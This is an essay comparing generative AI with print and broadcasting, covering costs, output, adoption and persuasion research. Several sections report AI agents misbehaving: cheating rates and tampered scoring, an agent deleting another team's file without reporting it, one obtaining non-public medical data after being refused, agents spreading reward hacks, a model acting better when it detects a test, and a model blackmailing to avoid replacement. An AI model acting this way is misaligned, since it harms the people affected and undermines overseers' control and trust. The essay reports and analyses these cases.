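Measuring a rate requires giving many agents the same tasks, as Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has done with 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In an example that Faisal reports, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

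| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are rough, with a confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

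Every agent in the table can act without a reader, but the worst cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best. This suggests a division like the one Qadri and colleagues recommend. The ability to act without a reader is structural, because it comes from connecting a model to accounts and machines. How much an agent cheats looks largely contingent, since it varies so much with how a developer trained the model, and even between models from the same developer. That gives some hope of fixing the problem, though a low rate can still mean many incidents. At a rate of 0.8 percent, a company that starts 10,000 agents a day should expect about 80 of them to cheat, if its work resembles the test.

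Some models behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one task. When the prompt opened with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it "very tentative". But if the effect is real, a safety test can make a model look better than it is in ordinary use. Printers presumably prepared for the Stationers' Company's searches of their workshops, but their presses worked the same way whether or not anyone was inspecting them.

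Automatic checks also miss things. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI model to flag cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting figures as minimums.

### When the readers are agents too

AI agents can also act and publish at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, where they made more than 15,000 edits and ran their own message board. No editor approved the posts, and the audience was other agents. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Officials can hardly step in until they know about such an incident, and no US law requires OpenAI to tell them.

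A message board like that restores the familiar sequence of writer, copy and reader, but without people. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how a bad idea travels along such a sequence. The agents could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. A submission counted as a cheat if it passed an automatic check without properly solving the problem.

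In the first round, 33 percent of agents cheated when they saw an empty record and were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated when an AI reviewer had turned it down. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70 percent of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen only an empty record. Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

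People copy each other's bad ideas too, as they did with the *Malleus*. But its readers differed in education, faith and interests, and some of them, like Johann Weyer, argued against it. Two agents running on the same model are more alike than two human readers, so an example that sways one will probably sway the other. If so, adding agents to check each other's work gives less protection than adding human readers would.

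The experiments don't show that agents will pass along every bad idea. The tasks had checks that an agent could fool, and an agent told that work that passes them will be accepted might reasonably take that as permission to fool them.

### Are the agents "going rogue"?

News reports often describe such incidents as AI "going rogue". Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, think this is a mistake. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, discuss the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. (The employee was fictional, part of a test.) Their argument goes roughly as follows:

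1. A rogue AI would pursue a harmless request so single-mindedly that it would do anything, however ruinous, to carry it out.
2. To be that dangerous, it would have to cope with real situations that nobody had prepared it for.
3. Coping with such situations involves noticing when a plan has stopped making sense, and reconsidering it.
4. So an AI general enough to be that dangerous would not carry out a command so mindlessly.

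A chess engine does pursue a single goal, but it works only with legal positions and never has to evaluate whether the game is worth winning. Some writers describe language models as "plot extenders". In their view, a model continues whatever story its instructions began and can't recognize the story itself as absurd. They attribute apparent rebellion to the limits of the model's intelligence.

The third step is doubtful. Many capable people have carried out senseless orders efficiently, and breaking into a website takes a different skill from judging when not to. An agent might be very good at overcoming obstacles while often failing to recognise when an obstacle is there for a reason.

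"Plot extender" describes what happened in June rather well, though. A human research assistant who found the institute's data closed to outsiders would probably have concluded that the public wasn't meant to have it. The agent looked for another way to get information on medical spending. It seems to have treated the refusal as a technical problem, which is how Archer and Suhendra expect a language model to treat every setback.

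The "obligation to be subservient" case sounds more like a revolt. Someone who doubts that the machine acts on its own could answer that a program trained on decades of science fiction about disobedient machines will sometimes continue one of those stories. The agent read Services Australia's files whichever explanation is right, so the question matters less to Services Australia than to a philosopher.

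If anything, their argument widens the gap between AI and print. A reader can stop halfway through a pamphlet and consider whether its plan is a good one, but they deny that a model can do the same. If they are right, the agent removes the reader without replacing the reader's judgment. They argue that the fear of rebellious machines hides the real risk and the means of controlling it, not that AI is safe.

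The cheating rates are harder for them to explain. These range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent among broadly similar models, so training can apparently make a model stay within a boundary far more often, whether or not the model reflects on anything.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, are more confident that people will stay in charge. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It separates a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what it is in a position to change). A model may write a flawless letter of dismissal, but it can't sack anyone unless an employer gives it the authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect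 people and organisations to keep most of the control even over AI much more advanced than today's, and expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI chose to run the Medicare agent without its usual safeguards and with a connection to the internet. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the agent out. The first six cases in OpenAI's new disclosures all came from training and testing, where a company may not yet have applied the restrictions it puts on a finished product. None of this suggests that people had lost the ability to limit what an agent can access.

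But nobody gave the Medicare agent access to non-public files. OpenAI gave it a research task, and it was capable enough to get the access by itself. An agent that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems can gain power that no one granted it. The distinction between capability and power therefore works less well for anything protected by a password than for sacking people, where the authority depends on other people recognising it.

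Controlling an agent also requires monitoring it. OpenAI knows more about its agents than nearly any customer will, and it still took almost eight weeks to find this incident in its own records. A hospital or small firm that hands its accounts to an agent may have nobody reading the records. Whether they hire someone to do so will depend partly on who has to pay when an agent causes damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome over decades, so one summer of problems at one company can't refute it. But they did try to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. A reasonable sign to watch is whether organisations give an agent more access only after it has behaved well with less, or simply because a competitor has done so.

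### Machines that help build their successors

Printed books helped improve the press only by teaching the people who designed it. The engineers who built steam-powered presses in the nineteenth century had presumably learned a good deal from reading, but they took years to train and then had to build the machines. AI systems now do part of the research that produces the next AI systems, so some of the improvement no longer has to wait for a person to learn.

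The best outside estimate of how much this matters comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR, which had access to some of the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

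This is strong evidence that the loop exists at one company, but readers can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which question to study, could be slower.

A doubling doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, either. If each generation of AI makes research r times as fast, and each advance is h times as hard as the last, then every generation takes h/r times as long to build as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and h/r is 0.8, the next ones take 9.6 months, then about 7.7, and the whole infinite series would take 60 months, unless something like a chip shortage interrupted it. If h/r is 1.25, they take 15 months, then nearly 19, and progress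 slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work. A single measurement of a speed-up is consistent with both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, and the METR estimate doesn't prove them wrong, but the history of printing can't support them here, because no press did research that helped design the next one.

The modest reassurance argument depends on people noticing harms and responding in time. It is therefore weakest for agents that act unobserved, and weaker still if each generation arrives before anyone has finished checking the last. The alarm argument can now include harm that doesn't require an official with a court, but the published incidents are much better evidence for fearing unnoticed intrusions than for fearing persecution.

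## Comparing volume, cost and speed

People have less time to correct AI's mistakes if AI spreads faster than print did, or if it produces more than anyone can check. Speakers often call AI "faster and bigger" than print without saying what they have measured. "Bigger" could mean more works or a larger audience, and a million new songs that nobody plays are bigger than a hit record only in the number of works.

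Four quantities need separate figures. The cost of composing is what it takes to make a new work, and the cost of copying is what it takes to get the same work to one more person. Output is the number of works or copies produced in a given time. Attention is the time people spend reading, listening to or watching them. Print, broadcasting and generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or music) changed these in different ways:

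| | Print | Broadcasting | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing | Cost about as much as before | Cost about as much as before | Costs far less |
| Copying | Cost far less | Cost the station nothing for each further listener | Already cost almost nothing online |
| Output | Grew over decades | At most 24 hours a day per station | Grows within months |
| Attention | Depended on literacy and prices | Gathered around a few programmes | Still depends on people's free time |

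A radio play needs a writer, actors and a studio whether one household tunes in or a million do. If it costs $10,000 to make, that is $10,000 per household for an audience of one, but only one cent for an audience of a million. Households also have to buy receivers, which the station doesn't pay for. A printer can't get the cost per copy that low, because every copy needs paper and delivery.

### What happened to the price of a book

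A scribe copied about 3,000 words a day, according to Our World in Data, so a book of 100,000 words took about 33 working days. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence printed 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues* for three florins, whereas a scribe would have made one copy for one florin. On those figures, print cut the cost per copy by a factor of about 340.

The prices readers paid fell far less than that. Dittmar puts the fall between 1450 and 1500 at two-thirds. The Ripoli figure probably covers the work of printing but not the paper. Books were also expensive to transport, because they were heavy and spoiled easily in the damp. Even in the late 1500s, a journey of 360 kilometres added 20 percent to a book's price, and sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

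But prices kept falling. Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold, writing for LSE, found that they dropped by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg. Over a hundred years that leaves

0.976^100 ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percent of the original price. Some of this happened because the books themselves changed. When Dittmar and Seabold allow for differences in content, formatting and illustrations, the yearly fall is 1.7 percent, which leaves 18 percent after a century.

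The changes in the books may have mattered more than the fall in their price. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), the economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues that printing gave press owners a reason to make shorter, simpler books for poorer and less educated readers. It also made it more profitable for them to print different titles and trade them than to compete over the same one. The "price of a book" in 1450 and in 1550 therefore refers to two rather different products, and the same problem comes up with AI.

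Printing itself made copying cheap, but how much of the saving reached readers depended partly on how many printers competed in their city. Dittmar and Seabold found that book prices in a city fell by 25 percent when one more firm entered the market.

### Counting the books

Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated Western Europe's book production over thirteen centuries. Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* reproduces their figures, which in millions of copies are:

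| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | 2.7 | none |
| 15th | 5.0 | 12.6 |
| 16th | no estimate | 217 |
| 17th | no estimate | 532 |
| 18th | no estimate | 984 |

Printers made 12.6 million books in the fifteenth century, all in less than fifty years, or roughly 270,000 a year. In the sixteenth century they averaged about 2.2 million a year, eight times as many. In 1550 alone they made some 3 million, more than scribes produced in the whole fourteenth century.

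Output was growing before Gutenberg, however, as universities and lay readers bought more manuscripts. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that production had been doubling about every 104 years and afterwards doubled every 43. Annual growth rose from about 0.7 percent to 1.6 percent and continued at the higher rate for three hundred years.

All these numbers are rough. For printed books, Buringh and Van Zanden counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by a guess at the average print run. The total depends heavily on that guess. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* cites two older totals that both start from about 40,000 editions. One scholar assumed 250 copies of each and got 10 million items, while the other got 20 million, which implies 500 copies of each. Buringh and Van Zanden call their own estimates low because they made no allowance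 for books that have disappeared completely.

Their definition of a book also excludes anything shorter than 50 pages, which leaves out most of the pamphlets that made Luther famous. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how much religious argument circulated. Anyone using the history of print to warn about AI propaganda would do better to count pamphlets.

### What it costs to compose a book now

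Printing made the 1,025th copy of Plato cheap, but it didn't help authors write faster. An author who writes 1,000 words a day still needs 100 days for a 100,000-word book. Generative AI, by contrast, has cut the time needed to compose the text.

AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word, part of one or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English, that 100 tokens make about 75 words. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $40 per million tokens of output. So the book comes to

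100,000 words / 0.75 = 133,333 tokens,

133,333 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $5.33.

GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, costs $10 per million tokens, so the book would cost $1.33. At a discounted rate, GPT-6 Luna would produce the same number of words for about three cents.

The price is falling quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for its predecessor, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year, so they took about nine years to fall by the same 20 percent. The matching prices suggest that a second AI company may lower prices for customers, as a second printer did in a sixteenth-century town, although one pair of matching cuts is weak evidence.

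A real project would cost more than $5.33. Many models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills this as output. If a model used three tokens of reasoning for each token of the book, the cost would rise to $21.33. The model also has to process the earlier chapters to keep the plot straight. Suppose the book has 20 chapters of equal length, and the model processes everything written so far before it starts each new one. That adds about 1.27 million tokens of input, which at $8 per million costs $10.13, nearly twice as much as the writing. (Storing the earlier chapters for reuse, which OpenAI offers at a lower price, brings this below $2.)

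Even the number of tokens per word varies between models. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 split one document into 1.46 times as many tokens as the previous version did. At the same price per token, a customer would have paid 46 percent more for the same words.

All of these corrections are small compared with the cost of checking. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours and 40 minutes to read the book once. At $30 an hour, that is $200, almost forty times the basic generation cost of $5.33, and one reading won't catch every invented fact. The $5.33 also doesn't cover rewriting dull chapters or finding out whether anybody wants the book. Checking used to add little to the cost of writing, but it can be nearly the whole cost of an AI-generated book, so people in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

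The difference from print is larger for texts other than books. A printer could make a million copies of one letter, but would have had to set the type again for every different one. Email already made it cheap to send a million people the same letter, and AI now makes it cheap to send each of them a different one. With GPT-6.2 Sol, a million different 300-word letters take 400 million tokens and cost $4,000, or less than half a cent each.

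### Ninety thousand songs a day

The amount of material produced doesn't show how much of it people see or hear. Music streaming services can measure the difference because they count both uploads and plays. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on the busiest days, a level they first reached in July according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026).

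Yet those tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, Deezer judged up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks fraudulent, which usually means that somebody uses software to play a track repeatedly and collect the royalties. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would be between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

AI's share of uploads covers only the newest tracks, while its share of streams covers the whole catalogue, including decades of songs that people already love. The gap between the two therefore doesn't show that listeners have heard AI music and rejected it. Suppose that 5 percent of listening goes to tracks from the past year, that AI made half of those tracks, and that listeners choose among them at random. AI tracks would then get 2.5 percent of streams, well within Deezer's range, without anyone disliking them. A fair test would compare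 how often people played the AI and human tracks that arrived in the same month.

The low share of streams also partly reflects Deezer's decision to keep more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users exclude AI tracks from searches as well, and Belfiore reports that it will delete tracks that involve fraud or that nobody has played for months. A service that promoted AI music might find a different share.

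Listeners are not very good at noticing AI-generated music. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's own data show that 57 percent of people have some. AI music could still be a tiny share of streams, since one AI track in a playlist of 300 is enough to count. But these figures make it hard to argue that people avoid AI music because they can hear the difference.

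### Half of new articles, give or take

For text, one widely quoted estimate comes from Graphite, a search-marketing company. In October 2025 it published an analysis of 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. By November 2024, slightly more than half of new articles met that definition. The share then stayed roughly level until the data ended in May 2025.

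The detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human articles and missed 0.6 percent of AI ones. If the true share of AI articles is p, the detector will flag

0.994p + 0.042(1 − p).

When the detector flags 50 percent of articles, the true share, p, is about 48 percent, so the errors hardly matter. If it had flagged 5 percent, the true share would be under 1 percent and most of the flagged articles would be false alarms.

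Those error rates are uncertain. Graphite sensibly estimated the false alarms from articles published before ChatGPT, but it estimated the misses from articles it had generated with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A detector that recognises unedited GPT-4o text may do much worse on a newer model, or on a draft that a person has rewritten. Articles are also only part of the web, which includes shops, forums and an enormous number of comments.

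Graphite found a similar gap between supply and attention. Humans wrote about 86 percent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Graphite helps companies get noticed in searches, so it has some interest in the subject, but its finding fits what Deezer sees in music. In both cases, whoever runs the filter decides how much of the AI-generated material reaches people.

### A crowd for $67 a day

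AI-generated content that gets only a small share of total attention can still matter if the people it reaches don't know that it is artificial. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026), describes a swarm as a set of AI agents that run many fake online personas towards a common goal. Each persona has a consistent identity and a memory of past conversations. The swarm can join real communities, vary its wording so that the posts don't look coordinated, and adjust its approach in response to replies.

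People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to have reached it independently. Schroeder and colleagues worry that a swarm of AI personas could fake this agreement. Readers could see that a pamphleteer's thousand copies were all the same pamphlet, whereas a thousand personas can look like a thousand different people.

The text for such a crowd is very cheap. If 10,000 personas each write ten 50-word posts a day, they produce 5 million words, or about 6.7 million tokens. With GPT-6.2 Sol this costs $67 a day, not counting the cost of processing real people's replies. Setting up 10,000 accounts that a platform doesn't delete is probably harder than generating the text, so platforms can intervene better by targeting the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious coordination between accounts rather than judging posts one at a time.

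Their article warns about what swarms could do but doesn't measure how many exist. We also can't tell from the cost of a fake crowd whether it changes anyone's mind.

### When to start the clock

By 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press, according to VoxEU. The obstacle was the secrecy around casting type, rather than guild rules, which didn't cover printing. Nobody published a manual on casting type until 1540. By contrast, anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT on the day it came out.

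Radio and television spread faster than print, even though people had to buy an expensive set. The US census found a radio in 40 percent of households in 1930 and 83 percent in 1940. Television went from about 9 percent of American households in 1950 to 87 percent in 1960. In August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, a survey found that about 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI.

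Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, calls AI's speed of adoption unprecedented, even compared with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. This is probably right for first use, but these percentages count different things. A household with a television had usually paid several weeks' wages for it and watched it most evenings, whereas a person who "used generative AI" may have only asked a free chatbot one question. Part of AI's speed is also due to earlier technologies, because people already owned the phones and computers they needed to use it.

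How fast a technology appears to spread can also depend on the starting date. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues date the change to print from 1450 to 1550, radio from 1890 to 1950 and television from 1950 to 1970. By those dates radio took 60 years, but it took about 20 if the count starts with the first regular broadcasts in the 1920s. Similarly, AI looks very fast if the count starts in November 2022, and slow if it starts in 1956 with Simon and Newell's theorem-proving program.

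### First use and changed practice

Print took much longer to change how people worked. Luca Pacioli published the first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, more than forty years after Gutenberg's invention. Dittmar notes that economists have found no effect of the press on economy-wide productivity, much as they found none from computers until the mid-1990s.

The change is visible in universities, for example. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned no more than a skilled worker. According to Dittmar and Seabold, professors' pay rose sharply once printing reached Italy in the late 1460s and 1470s, most of all for those who taught scientific subjects such as medicine and astronomy. Universities also moved their courses towards science, but this took decades, far longer than it took a city to set up a press.

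Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and changes in how people work. Their favourite precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged their buildings, machines and staff around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out how little most users in the 2024 survey relied on AI. The economists who ran it estimated that AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

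Suppose a council needs ten hours of work to issue a leaflet: two for writing it and eight for checking the facts, getting approval and delivering it. If AI makes the writing a hundred times as fast, the total falls from 10 hours to 8.02. Making it a thousand times as fast saves only about another minute. Better models can't help much while the other eight hours of work stay the same.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Writing the council's leaflet involves both kinds of task, since a computer can check its spelling but not whether it will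 frighten people unnecessarily.

### Could AI shorten the delay?

The counterargument is that AI may also take over the other eight hours. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old records and draft the training for staff. If AI did nine of the council's ten hours of work a hundred times as fast, the job would take 1.09 hours. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the work AI can take over, and how soon.

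That fraction seems to be rising. The Remote Labor Index gives AI real freelance projects and counts how often its work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9 percent for the previous version. A client who can hand over an entire project doesn't have to reorganise anything. But a model with this score still falls short on most projects, so someone has to check its work to find the failures, as with the $5.33 book.

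New firms may also adopt a technology faster than old ones. Printing fell outside the guild rules, so it could spread without scribes' workshops converting to it. A company that starts with AI agents has no old routines to give up, and its competitors may have to follow. This is easier for new design studios than for new hospitals, which need a licence before they can treat anyone.

Sometimes a small change removes the delay. In August 2025 Sam Altman reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, although the first of these was nearly a year old. The figure rose to 7 percent within days of the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the low use in the first year, while their opponents can cite how quickly use rose once nobody had to choose a model. The figures only measure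 which model people used, not whether they worked differently afterwards.

Makrehchi suggests a test that could eventually decide between the two views. AI resembles earlier technologies if schools, courts and labour markets adapt to it over years, but not if it overwhelms them within months. The result may differ between institutions. Teachers had to deal with AI-written essays within weeks of ChatGPT's release, while most courts still work much as they did in 2022.

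The alarm argument's third step, that AI makes frightening claims cheaper to produce and spread, is therefore only half new. AI has made these claims far cheaper to write, but the internet had already made them cheap to spread, and they still have to compete for people's attention. The modest reassurance argument has a bigger problem where checking a text costs forty times as much as generating it, because people can correct only the mistakes that somebody has had time to find.

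## Comparing persuasion by broadcast with persuasion by chatbot

A million cheap letters affect public opinion only if they change some readers' minds. For about a century, social scientists have studied how broadcasts change minds, and the supposed *War of the Worlds* panic is among their weakest evidence. The best studies measure how people voted, or whom they attacked, after a new station reached them. Whether those results apply to chatbots depends partly on how similar the two kinds of persuasion are.

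A broadcast gives everyone the same message in public, and the speaker can't hear what listeners think of it. A chatbot's messages are private and depend on what the person has typed, so they can answer objections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a chatbot argues that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. A participant objects that these students haven't followed the legal route. The chatbot replies that many of them have no legal route, because they would need an employer to sponsor them for skills they can't learn without college. An advertiser could make the same point on television, but would have to guess that viewers had this objection.

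In these respects a chatbot is more like a canvasser than a television station, except that a campaign doesn't have to hire and train another chatbot for each conversation.

Speaking in public has advantages too. People who hear a speech on the radio know that their neighbours may have heard it, which makes it easier for them to act together. But opponents can also hear it and reply. Normally, only the user and the company that runs a chatbot know what it says.

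### Towns with and without Fox News

Conservatives are more likely to choose a conservative channel, so economists look for a natural experiment, as Dittmar did with distance from Mainz. They need something that affects who can receive the channel but is unrelated to those people's opinions.

Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to persuade local cable companies one by one to carry it, so neighbouring towns got it in different years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by the election of November 2000. The change in the Republican share of the presidential vote from 1996 to 2000 was 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. Between 1988 and 1996, the towns that later got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than the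 others.

That figure covers everyone who voted, including people who never watched. To estimate the effect on viewers, one has to divide it by the share of voters whom the channel could have converted. Suppose its arrival brings in 10 viewers for every 100 voters, and half of them would have voted Republican anyway. Only 5 remain to be persuaded, so a rise of 0.5 points means that the channel convinced

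0.5 / 5 = 10 percent of them.

DellaVigna and Kaplan put the real rate between 3 and 8 percent if a viewer is anyone who remembers watching in the past week, and between 11 and 28 percent if a viewer must have watched for a full half hour. They attribute about 200,000 votes nationally to the channel and think it probably decided the election, which came down to a few hundred votes in Florida.

An earlier draft of the study found no effect, so the result may depend on the data and the method. The towns with Fox News were also more than twice as large as the others, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the analysis adjusted for such differences. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competition limits any one channel's influence.

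### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used the uneven reach of radio in a similar way. While the Weimar government was broadcasting political news that favoured it, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts favoured the Nazis, and access to radio helped them in that year's election. Later, anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had long been strong, and they backfired where it had been weak. Radio's reach came from the structure of the technology, but whom it helped depended on who controlled it and what listeners already believed.

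In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had set up, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not others, so Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, could compare reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. He attributes the participation of about 51,000 people, or 10 percent of all perpetrators, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not incite killing, made no difference, so the cause was probably RTLM's content rather than access to radio.

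Much of the effect was indirect. He calculated that the station led some 6,000 people to join militia violence in villages that could receive it, and another 16,000 through contact with neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

Besides changing opinions, the broadcasts made it clear that the government wanted the killings and would not punish them, and a listener could act on this without hating anyone more than before. This effect would be harder to produce with a private chatbot, because its users can't tell whether their neighbours have received the same message.

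FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence* introduces an article by Gordon Danning, who challenges the estimate of 10 percent because Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear the station, not whether they listened. A village could have perfect reception but few working radios. FIRE campaigns for free speech and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable and also applies to the German study. DellaVigna and Kaplan, by contrast, had surveys of who was watching.

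Straus (2007), in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence*, had already rejected the popular belief that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide. He studied the timing, reach and content of the broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators, and found that radio mattered only under certain conditions. His finding is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's figure, which attributes 90 percent of the participation to other causes.

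### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers who study chatbots can decide at random who receives which message, so they don't have to rely on hills or cable contracts to determine who could receive a broadcast. In the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A typical conversation moved them about 9 points further towards the model's side than a control group. The researchers also tested 200-word messages written by two of the models, and conversations with those models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than the messages.

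The most persuasive technique was using facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than using no particular technique. Training mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, believed to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues expect ten times as much computing power to add only 1.6 points.

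The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining everything that increased persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation.

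The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, however. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs out of true ones.

Telling a model to use facts may not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that this instruction slightly increased the persuasive effect of three models but reduced that of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

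### Voters, and what the chatbot knows about them

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters. In the American experiment, a few rounds of chat with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale of 0 to 100. A model that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. According to Science in Poland, the study estimates that these effects were roughly four times those of advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

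Scientific American reports larger shifts among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. By 2024, most Americans had heard a lot about Trump and very little about that measure, which may be why the chatbots had more influence on opinions about the measure.

All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have put them on their guard, or made them more cooperative than someone who meets a persuasive chatbot by accident. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that the chatbots' factual claims were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions.

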